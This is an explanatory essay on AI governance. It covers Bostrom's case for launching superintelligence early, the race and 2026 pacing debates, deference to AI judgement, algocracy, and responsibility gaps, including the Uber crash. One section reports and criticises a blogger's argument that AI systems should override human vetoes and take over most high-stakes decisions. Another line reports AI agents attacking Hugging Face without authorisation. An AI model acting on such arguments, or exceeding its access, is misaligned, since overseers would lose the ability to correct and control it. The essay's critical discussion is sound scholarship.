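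The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It spreads a 40-year life expectancy evenly, so 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. The actual figure, 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate, the formula's risk at launch in the 10% row falls from 19% to about 6%, although the death rate would rise as today's population aged. By the waiting rule, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points, even if AI could prevent every other death from the day of its release.

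Bostrom accepts that the case for haste also weakens if medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people care about. He says people want humanity to continue, and many would refuse to risk everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000. Haggstrom cites no survey, but he doesn't need to show that everyone would refuse. A surgeon who operates on a patient after she declines wrongs her, even if the surgery would raise her life expectancy.

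He also objects that Bostrom's totals exclude future generations, who would never be born if everyone died. Bostrom's own work from 2003 showed that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. The 2026 paper's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Bostrom says that he has set future people aside and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

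Haggstrom thinks such caveats let Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally. That criticism is partly unfair, since a philosopher can work out what a moral view implies without endorsing it. But comparisons like the one to surgery are easier to repeat than the assumptions behind them.

Haggstrom's strongest objection is that a company launching superintelligence would be choosing for everybody, while a patient who chooses surgery decides only for herself. He thinks that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, though that majority would still be risking the lives of the minority.

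Refusing to launch also imposes a burden on people who didn't agree to it. Bostrom points out that the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A dying woman who wants to take the risk can't take it alone, because the launch would also endanger her healthy neighbours. Life expectancy doesn't determine whose wishes should prevail, and a company has no obvious right to decide for them.

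### The race argument

Since 2025, the US administration has argued that America must develop AI quickly or lose to its rivals. President Trump signed an order in January 2025 to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That July, the administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

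The argument rightly assumes that waiting does little good if someone else releases the same technology anyway. In the hospital example, suppose a rival is 90% likely to release a similar system with the same chance of killing a million people. The first company's delay then prevents only 1,000 expected deaths instead of 10,000. The company loses customers by waiting, but because the rival's system would also save patients, the delay forgoes only about 100 lives instead of 1,000. Waiting is still expected to save ten times as many lives as it forgoes.

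A race argument therefore also depends on the claim that the world would be worse off if the rival won. The rival might be less careful, or might be an authoritarian state that would use AI to dominate others. Either risk can be a good reason to stay ahead, but only if the leader is really more careful and can use its lead to make the outcome safer. If the leader gives up its precautions to keep its lead, it loses much of its reason for racing.

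Race arguments can also help create the race. If American officials say the winner will dominate, Chinese officials have more reason to hurry, and their haste then seems to prove the Americans right. Something similar may happen between companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race too. Amodei defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which its safety practices spread because rivals compete for the same staff and customers. Both effects may be real, but it is hard to say which is larger because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

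Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as agreeing that they may soon need to slow down, but says that any company doing so alone would be at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The usual solution is an agreement that lets each side check whether the other is complying. Proof that rivals are racing is therefore a reason to seek such an agreement as well as a reason to hurry.

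### The calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that AI systems that automate AI research could improve too fast for people to understand or control. They also wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

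The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. This modest request helps explain why competitors could all sign, and it did not require any of them to slow down.

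In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to go further and work together on pacing. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei went further than the July statement that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk is extinction and the extra time cuts it by even a few percentage points, the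 delay easily passes the waiting rule. However, he did not estimate the reduction, which depends on what researchers do with the time.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from systems that companies use internally.

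Trump's refusal left the plan without the government support that Amodei said some forms of coordination would need. Although the administration rejected a general slowdown, it has held back particular products for security reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable.

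China's response was also hostile. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion, because he also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. These limits make it safer for America to slow down but give China less reason to agree.

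Bostrom lists several ways a badly designed pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to accept a later, more important one. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months. He thinks that if the United States and China were level, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

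In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. That is a fair correction to Bostrom's models, in which risk falls at a set rate however developers behave. Thezvi replies that Amodei asserts but does not show that careful work can make the risks very small. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can still set an example on safety. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing the influence it cites as a reason for competing at the frontier.

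## Whether better judgement gives an AI authority

Haggstrom objected that a company launching superintelligence would be deciding for everybody. He could object the same way even if the company had judged the risks correctly, because good judgement doesn't by itself give anyone a right to decide for other people.

Suppose a government is considering raising fuel tax by 20 cents a litre. An AI system forecasts how much money the tax would raise and who would pay it. It then judges whether the tax is fair to people in the countryside, who drive long distances and have few buses. Finally, it enacts the tax, and every driver has to pay. Ministers could trust the forecast completely and still refuse to let the system decide what is fair or make the law.

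### Facts: replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers call someone an "epistemic authority" if that person is much better placed than you to find out the truth about a subject, as a virologist is about viruses. Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you know what the authority thinks.

Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons for a belief, which she calls preemption in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). An official who treats the AI system's forecast this way believes the figure because the system produced it, rather than averaging it with her own estimate. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this reason doesn't depend on what the authority happens to believe. If the system had forecast revenue of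 $3 billion instead of $4 billion, the official would have had the same reason to believe $3 billion.

Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who wrote about authority over action, and applied it to belief. Raz thought someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by weighing those reasons yourself. Zagzebski accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority in this sense, though a weaker one than a person, because trust between people strengthens authority.

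The main argument for preemption is about track records. Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that Raz thought people who always adopt an authority's judgement reduce their rate of mistakes to the authority's. If they also give weight to their own judgement, they keep some of their own mistakes. Himmelreich's case for committing in advance to follow an AI system depends on similar reasoning.

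On the rival "total evidence" view, the authority's opinion is a weighty reason that you should add to your own. A simple calculation shows when adding helps. Suppose the system's forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of 5% and the officials' forecasts one of 15%. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the ministry gives the officials' forecast a weight of w and the system's a weight of 1 − w, the typical error of the combined forecast, in percent, is

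√[(1 − w)² × 5² + w² × 15²]

The combined error is smallest when w is 10%, at about 4.7%, slightly better than the system alone. But if the ministry weighted the two forecasts equally, the error would be 7.9%, and giving the officials any weight above 20% would be worse than ignoring them. Adding one's own reasons is best in principle, but the gain here is small, and people who overrate their own judgement would do better to preempt, relying on the system alone.

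Even this gain requires the officials to have information that the system lacks. If both forecasts rely on the same survey of drivers, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Once the correlation between their errors reaches one third, the officials' forecast adds nothing.

Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński about training as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully planned to fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to take another way at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor probably knew better, but he may not have considered Bocheński's reasons, and obeying could have been a mistake if Bocheński had just seen a storm warning that the instructor had missed. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that people should neither always add their own reasons to an authority's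 nor always replace their own with the authority's. The calculation supports this, because the better policy depends on how far ahead the authority is and on what the other person knows independently.

Arnon Keren, another philosopher, points out that someone who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that an authority can recommend suspending judgement too, so following it still produces the better record. Her reply works only for an AI system that reports when it can't give a reliable answer. A system that always produces a revenue figure doesn't warn the ministry when to suspend judgement.

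### Evidence that should cancel deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output has no medical reasons for her diagnosis. Lange adds that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt as a struggling expert might. Today's chatbots do express doubt, but that helps only if they express it more often when they are wrong.

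He proposes that users defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system. A model tested on small tax rises may be a poor guide to a doubling.
- Undermined reliability: the system shows bias or recurring errors. It may have underestimated the cost to rural households three times in a row.
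- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees. The central bank's model might forecast half the revenue.
- Novel evidence: the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider. An official may have just learned that a neighbouring country is about to cut its own fuel tax, so that drivers near the border will fill up there.

Somebody has to notice this evidence and decide what to do about it, so Lange can argue for human control without relying on accountability or rights. He also thinks looking for such evidence would keep experts in practice.

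People have a clear advantage over software only with novel evidence, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, and they tend to see too many such exceptions. Software can detect that a question falls outside a model's tested range and compare two models' forecasts.

Lange's rule is also closer to preemption than to the total evidence view he defends. When none of his four situations applies, the user defers, and her own reasons don't affect what she believes. She has to keep checking for those situations, but people who supervise reliable systems usually stop checking. A government that wanted the benefit of his rule would have to pay somebody to check, such as an independent forecasting office.

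Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve this default deference. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to find out when something has gone wrong. Some medical imaging systems come close. A tax forecaster could too, because the ministry learns the actual revenue each year.

### Why moral judgement may be different

Taking somebody's word on a moral question seems odder than taking it on a factual one. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of eating meat. You can trust a knowledgeable friend about whether animals can suffer. But if you accept her answer on whether eating meat is wrong without hearing her reasons, you seem to have skipped some thinking you should have done yourself.

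Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. These abilities take practice, so a friend can't usually pass them on just by stating a conclusion.

Suppose an AI system correctly tells a minister that the fuel tax is unfair to rural drivers. She may now know that the tax is unfair. If she also understands why, she can explain that these drivers have no other way to get to work. She can also see that a rebate for each rural household would reduce the problem, and that a tax on heating oil might raise the same one. If she had only the verdict, she would have to ask the system again each time.

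Hills also values understanding because people should do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to acts rightly, but she thinks he deserves less moral credit than one who sees why cheating is wrong. McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, agrees that people who defer on moral questions fall short of this ideal, although she thinks deference can be appropriate and can give them moral knowledge. She adds that we expect people to be able to give reasons for their moral views.

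That expectation is stronger for a government than for a friend. A driver who can no longer afford to commute can reasonably ask why the tax is fair, and replying that the system judged it fair would not answer the question. This is one reason some laws provide for human decisions. But a minister could give reasons that an AI system produced, just as ministers already give reasons that civil servants have written for them.

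The argument about moral credit has less force in government. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, but denies that people would do better to ignore reliable moral testimony. If the system is right that the tax is unfair and the minister would have got it wrong, rural drivers gain nothing from her reaching her own conclusion. Hills herself allows that some people should defer. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposed sexism but was bad at recognising all but the most obvious cases. Jones thought he should have accepted the judgement of women who were better at it.

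Experience may matter too. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A farm worker who has had to choose between petrol and food may understand better than the minister or the AI system what the tax does to people. That is a reason to hear from the people who would pay the tax before deciding what is fair.

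Another explanation of the oddness, from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that deferring on a moral question looks suspicious because we usually have no reason to think other people are better at morality than we are, so we would be deferring to an equal. If that is right, the suspicion should fade once an AI system really is better at morality than we are.

People would still have to find out that the AI system's judgement was better, and McGrath explains why this is hard. A ministry can compare revenue forecasts with actual revenue, but nobody can look up whether a tax was fair. We normally credit people with good moral judgement when they agree with us on particular cases, so an AI system that often disagreed with us would seem to have bad judgement even if its judgement were better than ours. We can still test whether its answers are consistent. If it calls the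 tax fair when asked about "motorists" and unfair when asked about "drivers", it is unreliable whatever the right answer is. But passing such tests would not show that its judgements are right, because it could make the same mistake every time.

### Artificial moral advisers

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed AI software that would partly avoid this problem. The user tells the program what matters to her. It then gathers the relevant facts, applies her principles consistently and recommends an option, which she can reject. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled it on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is free of bias, but their adviser starts from the user's principles.

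A minister might tell such a program that people should pay according to their means. It could then point out that the fuel tax would take 4% of income from poor rural households and 1% from rich urban ones, which conflicts with her principle. To accept this, she only needs to believe that the program's facts are right and that it has applied her principle correctly, not that it is wiser than she is. But it wouldn't tell her that the principle was wrong. Unless its makers restricted the values it would accept, it would give a minister who cared nothing for rural people consistent advice on how to neglect them.

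An adviser can also help people understand. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when the person receiving it cooperates with the speaker instead of just deferring. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, who may not know the answer but help others see how their reasons fit together. An AI adviser that worked this way would avoid much of Hills's objection, since she does not oppose advice that people assess critically.

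People may not assess an AI's moral advice critically. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received arguments for both sides. They then showed participants one of these answers. Participants' judgements moved towards the answer they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but most said they would have made the same judgement without it.

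People also rate AI moral advice highly when they don't know its source. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations written by GPT-4 with others written by people. The participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist.

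*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people trusted an adviser less on moral questions when they knew it was an AI rather than a human. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human adviser.

These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so newer ones may give better advice. But higher ratings wouldn't show that the advice was right. Participants could judge it only by their own moral views and by how well it was written, which is the difficulty McGrath describes. The ratings do suggest that many voters would find an AI system's defence of a fuel tax convincing, whether or not the tax was fair.

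### Handing decisions to AIs that revise their values

An adviser that starts from its users' values will preserve their mistakes. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should go beyond those values and make most high-stakes decisions themselves. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a personal guest post while a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

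The blogger expects future AI systems to be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, but is very worried about handing power to systems that would lock in today's moral beliefs. Past societies tortured prisoners, launched needless wars and oppressed people because of their race or sex, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no errors that serious. Our errors might concern the suffering of wild animals or the treatment of any digital minds that can feel. The right AI systems would therefore reflect on moral arguments and change their values in response. They would pursue objective moral truths if these exist. If not, they would seek a compromise between the moral theories people would hold after careful reflection, giving each theory a share of the votes in a sort of parliament.

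Before any such handoff, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AI systems are good at philosophy and are not hiding other aims. The systems should also be far more intelligent than people and willing to revise their values, but only for good reasons. They should have a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. Bentham's Bulldog also wants a period before the handoff in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

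The blogger argues against keeping people permanently in charge with AIs as advisers. On this view, a human veto would make decisions worse, as Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a chess novice could veto his moves. People would also ignore the advice that mattered most, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

The chess comparison works only if people agree on the goal, which is what is in dispute. A novice's veto can only hinder a stronger chess player because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. People disagree about what a tax system should achieve, and a veto lets them reject the goal as well as the method.

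The test of philosophical ability is also weak. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best people. Philosophers' opinions are worth something, because they can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they dislike. But the handoff is meant to reach moral conclusions that people now reject, and people are worst at checking those. Suppose the system decided that traffic harms wild animals so badly that the fuel tax should triple. Voters who disagreed might be resisting moral progress, or they might have noticed an error in the system's reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog promises a later account of how to tell which, and the essay's case is incomplete without it.

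The argument about moral error is stronger against a permanent settlement of any kind. If our values probably contain serious mistakes, we shouldn't build AI systems that enforce them forever. The AI systems' values could contain serious mistakes too, which is a reason to keep any handoff reversible. The blogger agrees that an early handoff should include a legal process through which people could take power back. It would protect people only if the AI systems obeyed it even when they thought people were about to make a terrible mistake.

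### Algocracy and the right to rule

Under Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance, making the forecast is a task and enacting the tax is governance. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher considered what happens to legitimacy when governments rely on algorithms. He worried more about whether citizens could still understand public decisions and take part in them than about privacy. If an algorithm decides on grounds that nobody can follow, citizens can't effectively challenge the decision, even if it is a good one.

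Danaher thought there was no easy solution. Governments could refuse to use the algorithms, but they would lose the better decisions these can produce. They could also try to accommodate the algorithms, for example by having people review the results or by improving people's ability to understand them, but he doubted that this would work without sacrificing other things people value. His worry about understanding applies less to a system that can explain its decisions in plain language, provided that the explanations reflect how it actually reached them. His worry about participation remains, because a driver who fully understands the fuel tax may still have had no say in it.

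Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denied that knowing better gives them the right to govern. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but she has no authority to order him to.

Estlund also held that a government needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens can disagree about who is wise. A group chosen for its wisdom might share biases that nobody has yet identified. An AI system whose values come largely from one company's training might also have such biases. This objection matters least for the forecast, because citizens can check the system's past forecasts against what happened, and much more for fairness, where they have no such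 record.

Raz's account of authority leads to a different answer. If drivers would act better on their own reasons by obeying a navigation system than by deciding for themselves, the system seems to have authority over them. But Raz added the condition that, in the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons must be more important than deciding for oneself. Few people mind letting a navigation system choose a route. Citizens who think that governing themselves is worth some bad taxes can deny that the condition holds for taxation, so the dispute is then about how much self-government is worth.

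Bentham's Bulldog doubts that democratic participation is worth much in itself and suggests that handing power to AI could produce far better results. Future digital minds might vastly outnumber people. If AI systems were more likely than people to protect those minds, taking political power from one person might benefit billions of others. The argument depends on several uncertain claims, including that such minds will exist in vast numbers and will be able to suffer. It also gives little reason to let an AI system set a fuel tax now, when only the interests of people and animals are at stake.

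Estlund's position also has limits. He defended democracy partly because he thought it makes better decisions than chance would, so his defence depends partly on how good those decisions are. He also thought people can sometimes come under authority without agreeing to it. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who starts directing the rescue may gain authority over a passenger who refuses to help, because refusing is wrong. An AI system coordinating an evacuation might gain authority in the same way, but that authority would end with the emergency and wouldn't extend to decisions such as whether to impose a fuel tax.

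### Unelected experts and voting to defer

Citizens already live under decisions made by unelected experts. Central banks set interest rates, and courts strike down laws. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people hand power to representatives, and that nobody expects the public to vote on which cancer treatments to develop. If citizens accept all this, they can't reject government by AI merely because it is unelected.

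This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every public decision needs a vote, but these experts hold limited powers that other people gave them. A parliament typically sets a central bank's goal, questions its governor in public, and can change the law that gives the bank its independence. Unlike drivers facing a tax, patients can refuse a cancer treatment that experts have developed.

A parliament could give an AI system similarly limited powers. It might pass a law that sets an emissions target and lets the system move the fuel tax between 0 and 20 cents a litre to meet it. The law could also require rebates for rural households, so elected politicians would already have settled the main question of fairness. The system would then enact taxes in a narrow sense, with about as much legitimacy as a central bank has when it changes interest rates.

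A broader handoff might also seem legitimate if people voted for it. Suppose 60% of voters choose to let the AI system set every tax. The voters would then be the answer to Estlund's question of who made it the boss. The other 40% would have to obey, as the losing side does in any election.

The chance to win the next election usually gives losing voters a reason to accept the result. A vote to hand taxation permanently to an AI system would take that chance away from them, and from people too young to vote or not yet born. A majority therefore has much stronger grounds for giving an AI system power temporarily than permanently. A law that expired every four years unless parliament renewed it would avoid this objection.

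Bentham's Bulldog favours another democratic route, in which AI systems themselves gain political rights. Digital minds could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. The blogger sees granting them rights as an extension of the liberal tradition of giving rights to beings whose welfare matters. The proposal would be hard to dismiss if there were good evidence that AI systems had interests of their own. But equal votes work among people partly because no party can manufacture voters. A company that could run a million more copies of its model before an election could decide the result, so somebody would have to control who may create new voters, and how many. The essay does call for regulating the creation of new AIs.

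Even a law with an expiry date can become permanent in practice. After 20 years of AI-set taxes, parliament might have no officials who could write a budget, and its members might know the system's work only through the system's own summaries. They could still vote against renewal, but they would have nothing to replace the system with. To keep an alternative available, parliament would have to keep paying economists to draft budgets, even though it hoped not to need them.

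## Who answers for a decision no human made

If a parliament lets an AI system set a tax and the tax goes badly wrong, voters can still blame the parliament. Blame is harder to assign when a system kills somebody and no person chose the victim. The victim's family may want compensation or a trial, but the people who built the system, bought it and switched it on may all truthfully say that they neither intended nor expected the death. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes a harm for which no person deserves the blame.

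### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn from experience. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, made a similar argument about weapons. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on its code, so its makers and users may be unable to predict or control a particular act.
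3. Nobody therefore deserves blame for some of the harm that such systems do.
4. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
5. It is therefore wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets in this way.

Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the air force that it could attack the wrong people. The commander who sent it did not order this attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

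The argument's weakest point is its assumption that foresight is all or nothing. Suppose tests show that a weapon misidentifies one target in 500, and a commander plans 1,000 strikes. She can't know which strikes will go wrong, but she should expect about two errors, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. If she sends the weapon over a crowded town anyway, she deserves blame for taking that risk. If nobody has measured the error rate, or the weapon has kept learning since its tests, she may deserve blame for using it at all. A gap in responsibility remains only when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

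### Replies to the gap

One reply is to make somebody pay whether or not anyone was at fault, as many legal systems do when a defective product injures a customer. Courts can do this even when they can't establish who caused the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) cites British cases in which workers breathed asbestos at several workplaces and later developed a deadly cancer. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so the courts divided liability according to exposure. An employer responsible for 60% of a worker's exposure would pay 60% of the damages.

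Liability without fault compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It doesn't fully answer Sparrow, because a massacre calls for a finding of guilt as well as a payment, and foreign civilians can rarely sue the army that bombed them.

The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An official who has to sign such a promise might insist on better tests. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. The proposal works best if the official can also inspect the weapon and refuse to field it, but then she would deserve much of the blame even without the promise.

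Others think the gap is tolerable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that societies already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. Engineers build bridges to an agreed standard of safety, and if a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm, it may be nobody's fault. Blame falls on anyone who set the standard too low or failed to meet it. This is a good reply for a weapon with a known, low error rate. But the people who use a bridge usually belong to the society that sets its safety standard, while civilians in an enemy country have no say in how many mistaken deaths an attacking army will tolerate.

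### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in 2018, setting two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

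Israel's Harpy is a munition that circles over an area for hours and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored list. An officer might launch one to destroy air-defence radars without wanting to kill civilians, but the munition detects only radar signals and can't detect people.

| How the army uses it | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Over an empty desert, launched by an officer who knows its limits | Met, because no civilians are there for it to miss | Met |
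| Over a city, launched by the same officer | Not met, because it would attack a radar beside a hospital | Met, and the officer is to blame for choosing the city |
| Over the desert, after a software update that nobody explained to the officer | Possibly met | Not met, unless somebody else who understands the update answers for it |

In the first case, the army has meaningful control even though nobody approves the individual attack. Adding an approval step wouldn't necessarily help in the other two. If an operator sees only a dot on a map and has five seconds to approve, she has no more information about the hospital than the munition has.

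The tracking condition is hard to test, because somebody must decide which moral reasons are relevant. A weapon that carried out a commander's plan for a massacre would respond to his reasons, but not to the morally relevant ones. Officers and lawyers who disagree about how many civilian deaths a target justifies will also disagree about whether a weapon meets the condition.

### The overseer who takes the blame

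Putting a person in charge of an autonomous system can appear to close a responsibility gap while blaming the wrong person. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a human operator with little real control may absorb the blame when a whole system fails.

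In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the official investigation, Uber expected the employee to hover her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake without touching either, because touching them would turn off the self-driving mode.

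| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg, then spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else |
| 1.5 seconds | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The car warned the operator |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the wheel |

Nobody had programmed the software to recognise a pedestrian crossing the road outside a marked crossing, and investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any form. That overlooks the settlement Uber reached with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, although only the operator got a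 criminal record.

The operator was partly at fault. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable, for the reasons Bainbridge described in 1983, and it could have changed the car, the job or the warning system. The case is not a responsibility gap, since at least two parties were at fault, but the criminal law punished only the operator, who had less power than Uber to prevent the next crash.

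### How the design of the loop divides responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues analyse such arrangements with a tool from the theory of computation. They treat a human–machine system as a program that sometimes stops to put a question to a person, whose answers they represent as a function f. A question is "real" only if the answer can change the result in some way other than stopping the program. If M(x) is what the machine computes from an input x, the main designs are:

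- Trivial monitoring: the result is M(x), and the person can only let it go ahead or stop it.
- Endpoint action: the result is f(M(x)). The machine does its work, and then the person makes one real choice that settles the outcome.
- Involved interaction: the machine and the person take turns, with no fixed limit on the number of questions, and each can build on what the other has just done.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, her role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, her choice is an endpoint action. If it also prompts her for her departure time, stops and preferred type of road, and adjusts the plan after each answer, the interaction is involved. Trivial monitoring can include a human in the loop if the person must approve the result but can't alter it. The Uber operator's role is also counted as trivial monitoring, because she could brake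 or steer but could not correct the car's classification of what its sensors detected.

The designs divide responsibility differently. With trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, the person's role is easy to identify, because she chose to use the system and what to do with its output. But she may have had no way to tell whether that output was sound. In an involved interaction, she learns more about what the machine is doing from its questions, so she has a better chance of catching a fault. But if harm results, it may be hard to say which of her many answers or the machine's steps led to it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

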